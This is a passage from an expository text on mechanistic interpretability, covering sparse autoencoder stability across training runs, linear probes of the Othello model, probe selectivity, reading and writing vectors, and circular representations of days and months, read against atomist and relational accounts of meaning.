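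In Pythia 160M, a small model built for research, two dictionaries of about 33,000 elements each shared 42% of their elements. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 elements shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the elements in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training.

The choice of 0.7 as the cut-off matters little, because the cosines fell into two distinct groups, one high and one low. Otherwise, the cut-off could exaggerate the differences between runs, as lists of nearest neighbours did for word vectors.

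Many of the elements that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The element matched to it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a second run would produce the same element.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well and still have few elements in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its elements strictly matched the reference. For a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did.

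Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

### Changing how dictionaries are trained

Bussmann and colleagues blame the training objective, and their remedy is the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each contained in the next:

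Σₘ ‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖²

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary size m took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "Lily" using only its own elements. If the "Lily" element comes later in the order, the general element for female words has to stay active on the name.

With an average of 40 active elements per token, this design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. The drawbacks were small. The reconstructions explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. But the general elements are not obviously basic meanings. When Grindrod sampled such a dictionary, the innermost group included elements for forms of the verb "to be" and for error handling in a particular kind of software.

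*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that if a dictionary has fewer elements than the model has features, it merges features that tend to occur together. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small by design, so using one to fix absorption may make this merging worse. The paper proposes a modified Matryoshka autoencoder to limit the problem.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting does not ensure that different runs find the same elements. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) imposed a strict order on all the elements instead of ordering only a few nested groups. On two small models, this made runs more consistent than Matryoshka training did.

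Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think the pessimism is excessive. With TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, they obtained an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired elements from different runs, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest elements to 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less stable than the older autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty. The two results are hard to compare because the studies used different measures, dictionary sizes and parts of the model, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its best score.

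They also adapt a theorem on when a dictionary is unique. Suppose no two different sets of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector. Then, with enough varied data and perfect reconstruction, any two such dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their elements. The eight-element dictionary of colours and shapes fails this condition for k = 2, because "blue square" alone and "blue" with "square" produce the same vector. Real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem explains how consistency is possible but does not guarantee it.

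Two remedies from 2026 show how much of the problem comes from the method. A standard autoencoder computes all its coefficients in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead search for the best coefficients for each input before every dictionary update. In simulated data with equally common features, a standard TopK autoencoder recovered 3,072 known features almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18. The new method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 simulated settings. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent across runs, and its coefficients 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six existing methods.

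Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among elements still in use, the share that recurred across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the dictionary they examined most closely, only about 1,700 of 16,384 elements remained in use. They suspect most of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary.

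### Are the recurring features the real ones?

These results help an atomist who attributes the dictionaries' instability to the autoencoder. In the simulations, the true features existed, but a standard autoencoder missed them. In the case of "short", a real model contained the "starts with S" direction, which had its usual effect even though the dictionary's element for it did not activate. A model can therefore have definite features even when the dictionaries trained on it are unstable.

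The atomist can add that the features that recur across training runs are the real ones. The best evidence for this comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which compares 96 dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2 with only the seed changed. Just over half of the 16,384 elements in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%.

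Removing the stable elements harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable elements more often responded to spelling, with "substring" appearing in 39% of their labels compared with 11% for stable elements. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although automatically written labels could still score well. Recurrence therefore seems to reflect something the model has learned.

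Recurrence across runs doesn't prove that a feature is real, however. Absorption lowers the penalty in every run, so the same incomplete element could recur each time. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, dictionaries that agreed more between runs were also closer to the true features (correlation 0.90). But the simulated features occurred independently, which rules out the conditions that cause absorption.

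The share of stable elements also depends on the type of autoencoder. At similar sparsity, 81% of elements were stable with the older penalty and 52% with TopK, though the TopK dictionary explained more of the variance (89% compared with 83%). Rare features also recur less, so an atomist who accepts only recurring features may have to give up many of the specific ones that made atomism attractive.

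More training did not remove the unstable elements, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Their individual directions differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of the space each time, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 were almost perfectly consistent across runs, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

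If this explains the unstable elements in real models, what recurs across training runs in these cases is a multidimensional region, perhaps containing a curved shape that each run divides differently. An atomist could still hold that such a region has its content independently of all the others, but a single direction would no longer carry that content.

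## The Othello model and what a linear probe finds

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe tests for a property the analyst has chosen in advance. Its results are easiest to check in a board game, where the rules determine what is true of every position.

### Learning a board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

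Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, such as "E3", and had to predict the next one. It had no information about the rules, the colours or the existence of a board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a model whose training data excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorized games.

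Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation vector with one vector for each answer and picks the answer with the highest result. The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a model with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

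To test whether the model used the board state that the probe had found, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated this in each later layer, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 predictions per position were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

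### From black and white to mine and theirs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "theirs" on black's turns, and did the reverse on white's turns. With these labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75% with the labels "black" and "white".

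A small example shows how relabelling can make such a difference. Suppose a layer has two units. The first, m, is 1 if the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, t, is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's.

| Disc on D4 | Player to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | 1 | 1 |
| white | black | −1 | 1 |
| black | white | −1 | −1 |
| white | white | 1 | −1 |

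The two cases with a black disc lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the two cases with a white disc. This means a linear probe for "black" cannot work, although a linear probe for "mine" can read m directly. The colour is the product m × t, which a probe with hidden units can compute. If the first unit had recorded the colour instead, a linear probe could find "black" but not "mine", which would then be the product of the colour and t.

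*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might work out the board itself rather than read it from the model. Results from a model with random weights largely resolve this concern. Nonlinear probes got about a quarter of squares wrong on that model, so they could not reconstruct the board from any trace of the moves. But the concern was partly justified, because the probe probably did the last step, converting "mine" to "black".

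Nanda and colleagues also found signs of the "mine" and "theirs" coding in how the model computes the board. Some of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier moves to the current one, attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

Their intervention was also simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" vector to the activation vector in each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

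These interventions show that the model uses information about who holds each square, but they do not by themselves favour "mine" over "black". In any given position, changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is, so both studies tried to make the same change, and both succeeded. The new labels are preferable because a linear probe can read them and a single vector addition can change them.

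Whether the ownership of a board square "is a direction" therefore depended on the analyst's labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron that encodes the squared distance between two objects. We could describe this as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second is arguably more natural if the model is calculating gravity.

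Whether a linear probe for "mine" works on this model is an objective fact, even though the labels are chosen. But a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for something, because a probe with slightly different labels might succeed. A successful probe also leaves open how to describe what it found. "Mine" picks out the same discs as "black on black's turns and white on white's", so the probe's accuracy is no reason to prefer either description.

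### Relational content and what fixes it

"Mine" describes a relation between a disc and the player to move. This doesn't support a relational account of meaning, because such accounts are about what determines a feature's content, whether or not that content is itself a relation.

An atomist can accept relational contents. The concept UNCLE is about a family relation, but an atomist can say it has this content because of its link to uncles. Similarly, the direction for "D4 is mine" may have its content because it is active when the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move. This explanation doesn't depend on any other feature. Conversely, a relationalist can hold that "black" gets its content from its contrast with "white" and "empty", even though being black is not a relation between a disc and a player.

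Evidence for the relational account would have to concern what makes the direction mean "mine". The best candidate is its role in predicting legal moves. A move is legal when a line of the opponent's discs runs from an empty square to one of the player's own discs, so information that one square is "mine" affects the predictions only when combined with information about other squares.

Suppose the later layers of some model treated activity along this direction as a sign of an opponent's disc. The direction would still track the current player's discs, but the model would predict moves as if the player could capture them. An atomist would say the model misuses a correct representation. Someone who thinks a direction's role fixes its content could say the direction means "theirs" and is always wrong. In the actual model, the direction tracks the current player's discs and the later layers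 use it that way, so the experiments fit both accounts.

A linear probe classifies a square by comparing its scores for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", so adding the same vector to the probe's vectors for all three changes none of its answers. Training therefore determines the differences between the three vectors but not the vectors themselves. This results from how analysts build the probe and would be true whatever fixed the contents of the model's features, so its resemblance to Saussure's view of language is not evidence for a relational account of those features.

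More interesting relations hold between squares. With three labels for each of 64 squares, the linear probes have 192 directions, and a list of them does not record that 64 of them concern "mine" or that three concern D4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that shares these parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a linear map that turns the activation vector into a matrix B. The reading for square s and label c is

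rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per label. It was 99% accurate and had slightly more than half as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, which the model was never given. About 60% of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares. The row and column distances between squares accounted for 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activation vectors with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24%.

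They do not claim that the model itself stores squares and labels separately. If it does, "D4 is mine" is not a basic item, and an atomist would do better to treat "D4" and "mine" as basic. This decompositional view would need a rule for combining the parts as well as a list of them.

### What a probe's accuracy can establish

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task that the network it reads has not learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activation vectors from ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorize them word by word.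 A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize almost anything, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer's vectors are easier to match to the words they came from.

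Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we cannot tell whether the probe has relied on something irrelevant. It does not show that the property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on a control task comes only from the probe. If activation vectors make words easy to identify, they account for part of that success, and selectivity then measures the contributions of both the probe and the vectors.

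Another check is to measure how well a classifier can do without the computation that the model is supposed to perform. Garg (2026) did this for Othello in *How High Is 0.6?*, training classifiers on who last played on each square and how long ago, without working out which discs had changed colour. The best classifier labelled 80% of squares correctly as "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe of the model got 74%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of captured discs.

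Garg also calculated how much of the gap between this floor and a perfect score each probe closes:

(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 99% accurate against a baseline of 81%, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. A nonlinear probe for "black" and "white" was 89% accurate and closed 45% of the gap. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than earlier studies had used, which probably explains why the nonlinear probe was less accurate than in those studies.

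As with refusal, even a very accurate and selective probe shows only that information is *decodable*. Only an intervention can show that the model uses it. The Othello interventions are unusually strong evidence of use because the game's rules determine exactly how the predictions should change, and the model's predictions almost always changed that way.

These interventions don't rule out that the model also reaches the same predictions in other ways. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the represented board causally determines the model's outputs. This is a little too strong for the second half of a game, when Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves. Altering the represented board late in the game still had its usual effect,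 reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model probably combines several methods. The interventions also worked poorly when Nanda and colleagues changed too few layers, perhaps because later layers could still use information from the unaltered ones.

### Writing and reading a feature

Nanda and colleagues used the same vector to read a square and to change it, but the best vector for one task may be a poor choice for the other. In the toy layer from the first section, where "salt" was (1, 0) and "air conditioning" was (0.6, 0.8), an input about air conditioning produced (3, 4), which gave a false reading of 3 along "salt". If these are the layer's only two features, reading salt with (1, −0.75) instead gives 3 − 3 = 0 for this input, and an input about salt at strength 1 still gives 1.

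Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (this is a different Garg), separate two claims that people often treat as one when they say that models store features linearly. The first is that the activation vector is a sum of *representation vectors* aᵢ, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of its feature. The second is that a dot product with a *probe vector* bᵢ recovers that strength:

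x = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ and bᵢ · x ≈ zᵢ

The vectors aᵢ write features into the layer, and the vectors bᵢ read them out. For the readings to be accurate, bᵢ · aᵢ has to be close to 1, and bᵢ · aⱼ has to be close to 0 for every other feature j. aᵢ and bᵢ don't have to point the same way, and the writing vectors of different features don't have to be perpendicular.

Garg and colleagues give a construction that uses this freedom. Four dimensions and two features are enough to show how it works.

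| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| salt | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| roofs | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The dot product of each feature's reading and writing vectors is 1, and the dot product of either reading vector with the other feature's writing vector is 0. An input with salt at strength 2 and roofs at strength 1 produces (2, 1, 9, 0), and its dot products with the two reading vectors are exactly 2 and 1, the original strengths.

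All four vectors have length √10, so the cosine between the writing and reading vectors for "salt" is only 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees. The cosine between the writing vectors for "salt" and "roofs" is 9/10, and so is the cosine between their reading vectors. Replacing the 3s with larger numbers brings each feature's two vectors arbitrarily close to perpendicular. It also brings the two writing vectors arbitrarily close to the same direction, and does the same for the two reading vectors.

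Swapping the reading and writing vectors gives bad results. The dot products of (2, 1, 9, 0) with the two writing vectors are 29 and 28, which barely distinguish salt from roofs. Adding the reading vector for "salt" to an activation vector raises the salt reading by 10 but also raises the roofs reading by 9. Adding the writing vector for "salt" raises the salt reading by 1 and leaves the roofs reading unchanged.

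The construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if readings are exact and no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's writing and reading vectors is at least 1/γ². In the example γ is √10, so the cosine of 1/10 is the lowest possible. If no vector is longer than 1, each feature's two vectors must be identical and different features must be perpendicular.

The result concerns what is mathematically possible, and Garg and colleagues do not measure how far apart the two vectors are in real models. They are probably not very far apart in the Othello model, because adding the probe vector for one square seems to have left the others largely undisturbed. The distinction may matter more in language models, where it could help explain why linear probes in AxBench were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering towards it.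 Garg and colleagues also note that researchers have been unsure whether a sparse autoencoder's encoder vector or its dictionary direction is the feature's true direction.

In the four-dimensional example, neither the writing vector nor the reading vector is a good candidate for "the feature". If the feature is the writing vector, "salt" and "roofs" are almost the same feature, even though the layer distinguishes them perfectly. If it is the reading vector, steering with the salt feature also brings in roofs. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to affect its expression, and here a different vector best meets each requirement.

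Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, such as how much the text is about dogs. Such a feature exists independently of any model, and a particular model uses the two vectors to write and read it.

The distinction also affects what we take to carry a content. Someone who thinks outward causes fix content will look first at the writing vector, which an input about salt adds to the layer, while someone who thinks later effects fix it will look at the reading vectors that the next layers apply. The correct reading vector for "salt" depends on how the model writes its other features. If "air conditioning" in the toy layer moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), the reading vector for "salt" would have to change from (1, −0.75) to (1, 0), even though salt's own writing vector stayed the same. An atomist can accept this as a fact about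 the vehicles that carry content, but a label attached to a fixed reading direction would become less accurate if further training moved a different feature.

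## Days of the week on a circle

A direction suits a quantity that can be larger or smaller, such as how much a passage concerns salt. The days of the week are harder to arrange along a line, because the week repeats and Sunday leads back to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days in a circle (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

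They started with dictionaries for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, a small open model. They grouped elements with similar directions and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In both models, one group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. In GPT-2, a third group did so for the years of the twentieth century.

Several directions together might be several separate features, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for a single feature with more than one dimension. They call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, for example, and the directions for different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its coordinates satisfy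 x² + y² = 1. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both are nonzero at nearly every point. Real activation vectors fit the definition only to a degree. Engels and colleagues found few other groups that they could interpret.

### Adding days by rotation

We can number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day k at an angle of 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1. Its coordinates are x = cos(2πk/7) and y = sin(2πk/7).

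| Day | k | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Going forward n days adds φ = 2πn/7 to the angle, which rotates (x, y) to

(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

For two days after Saturday, cos φ is −0.22 and sin φ is 0.97. The new x is 0.22² + 0.97², which is 1 apart from rounding, and the new y is 0, so the answer is Monday. The rotation gives Monday directly, whereas ordinary addition gives 5 + 2 = 7 and needs a further step to turn 7 back into 0.

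Neither axis can do this alone. Tuesday and Sunday have the same x value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The y values all differ, but Monday's falls between Thursday's and Friday's.

Rotating the whole circle would change every day's coordinates, but Tuesday would still be one step after Monday. The arithmetic depends only on the steps between days, so a day's meaning seems to come from its position relative to the other days.

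But as with the colour networks, the distances alone do not determine which point is which day, because moving every label forward by one day would leave the distances unchanged. Something else has to determine which point is Monday, such as its link to the word "Monday".

### How models use the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 questions about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

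They then intervened on the activation vector at the word naming the starting day. They moved its point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

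Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their intervention is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that the models compute the answer by rotating the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses another method, working out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They located the part of the activation vector that holds the result and swapped it between questions. When they moved it from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and the swap never made it more likely to name a month. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

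The same method recovered correct sums on questions the model answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October." The swap produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example, in 63% of such cases.

The model combines the two numbers at layer 18 of 32, but a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. A group of 28 neurons does most of the adding, and switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. These neurons use circles that represent numbers and repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more steps, not every 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that require addition.

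### Steering around the circle

Adding a steering vector moves the activation vector in a straight line. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is near the centre of the circle and not close to any day. The midpoint of the arc from Monday to Thursday is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average late-layer activation vectors for the seven days. Steering along the curve moved the model's most probable answer from each day to the next, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not adjacent. Distances along the curve correlated with differences between the model's output probabilities at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for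 straight-line distances. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering requires finding the right geometry rather than the right direction.

Other studies found similar results. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a model's estimate of the mean of a normal distribution from 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight path made the model's predictions much too spread out by the time it reached 500, while steering along a curved path kept the spread roughly right. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found that curved steering outperformed straight steering, particularly where the activation space was most distorted.

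A smooth curve through seven points does not show that the points in between mean anything. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

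They also steered the model halfway from one day to the next and asked it to predict an hour. The prediction changed by about a minute at most. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day separately. When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation vectors moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it to a point between the days.

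The smooth results that Wurgaft and colleagues reported depended on steering close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring. They add that the days are themselves separate values, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

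The spokes make the circle look more like seven directions packed into a plane, each with a strength that varies with the model's confidence. Engels and colleagues had said that continuity would strengthen the case for a single circular feature, so the lack of continuity weakens that case.

### Activation vectors as sums of points on manifolds

Researchers call circles and other curved, low-dimensional shapes in activation space *manifolds*. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a model in which an activation vector is a sum of points, each on a different manifold:

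x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Only a few manifolds contribute to the activation for any one input. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, the activation might be a sum that includes a point on the circle of days and a point on a curve of temperatures. A direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight line from the origin, so the linear representation hypothesis is one version of this model.

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle in two main ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, a small, fixed group of elements covers the whole manifold. The coefficients can't be negative, but most autoencoders add a constant vector to every reconstruction. If the constant is (−1, −1), the elements (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild all seven days. Monday has coefficients of 2 and 1, and Thursday about 0.10 and 1.43.

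The dictionary could instead have one element pointing towards each day. Only the current day's element is active, with a coefficient of 1, and no constant is needed. This is *tiling*, in which each element covers part of the manifold.

The coefficients sum to 2 on average with capture but only 1 with tiling, so the sparsity penalty favours tiling whenever the dictionary has enough elements, just as it favoured a single element for "blue square". In a messier form of tiling, called *dilution*, many overlapping elements are active at each point, and no small group of elements accounts for the manifold.

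Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data, where the answer was known. They placed six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each input by adding points from four of the 48 shapes. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 elements. Capture was best when about four elements could be active at once, and worse with fewer or more. Allowing many active elements led to dilution. Even the best case must have fallen short of full capture, because four active elements for four shapes is only one each, and a circle needs two.

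They also trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a manifold well took many more elements than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some elements responded to years ending in a particular digit, and others to a particular decade. For days of the week, different elements responded to different days. Someone labelling these elements one at a time could easily miss that they belong together.

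### Finding elements that belong together

Elements that tile a circle can point in very different directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity may fail. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by when they are active, using the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if element i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

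exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often element i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if elements i and j tend to be active together, given the activity of the other elements, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture produces positive values within a group and clean tiling produces negative ones, so large values of either sign can reveal a manifold. Dilution produces a mixture, which is harder to recognize.

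In a small test with nine elements, three each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. On a full dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

Bhalla and colleagues think manifolds also help explain why dictionaries differ so much between training runs, since each run may tile the same circle differently, as happened with the simulated features confined to a plane. When they compared dictionaries, the elements' directions matched poorly, but their activity on points from a known manifold matched well. The match in activity is partly guaranteed, because any dictionary that reconstructs activation vectors well has to preserve the manifold's shape. Manifolds don't explain every failure, since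 feature absorption can happen without any curve.

They propose that interpretability should treat geometric objects, not just directions, as its basic units. They regard searching for groups in a finished dictionary as a workaround until new methods can find manifolds directly. They also admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Circles from word statistics

A circle can also appear when every feature is one-dimensional. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network on Wikipedia passages, each reduced to a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. The network had to compress each list and then reconstruct it. Each word was a single yes-or-no feature with its own direction, but when the network compressed each list to 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle.

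Overlap between directions caused false readings in the toy layer, but Prieto and colleagues found that it can help when features occur together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so when "December" contributes to the reading for "Christmas", that reading is often correct. Overlap also allows smaller weights, which many training methods favour. Twelve perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each month, have squared lengths totalling 12, but projecting them onto a plane reduces the total to 2. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

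Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the shape is a circle. How often two months occur together, allowing for how common each one is, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Word2vec, as Levy and Goldberg showed, approximates a table of such figures with dot products. Suppose the entry for months j and k is cos(a − b), where a = 2πj/12 and b = 2πk/12. Then

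cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

The right-hand side is the dot product of (cos a, sin a) and (cos b, sin b), so placing the months on a circle reproduces the table exactly. Real tables also contain higher-frequency waves, which add smaller oscillations in other dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in both word vectors and language models.

They then deleted every entry that paired one month with another from a table based on Wikipedia. The resulting word vectors still placed the months (excluding "May") in a circle, in the right order. The order came from seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach". A handful of these was enough to recover it, but number words were not. The months' positions therefore depend on words outside the circle as well as on each other.

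Some of these shapes don't come from words that occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the network had no correlations to copy, but it still learned a map. When they removed everything except the directions that encoded the cities' coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing only those directions reduced it to 22%. They distinguish features like these, which encode a value that the network needs for a calculation, from features that only encode whether something is present.

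The days and months in language models look more like the second kind. The gaps between days seem empty, and Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic without rotating the circle. Models do read the starting day from the circle, though, so it still has a role in the computation.

### A relational unit or a larger atom

Treating manifolds as units doesn't show that the relational account is right. The sum that Bhalla and colleagues propose doesn't specify any relation between one manifold and another, so it is as compatible with atomism as a list of directions is. By LePore's test, the circle of days is atomic if a network could have that circle and no other meaningful feature. The geometry doesn't rule this out, so the whole circle could be an atom, though a larger one than a single direction.

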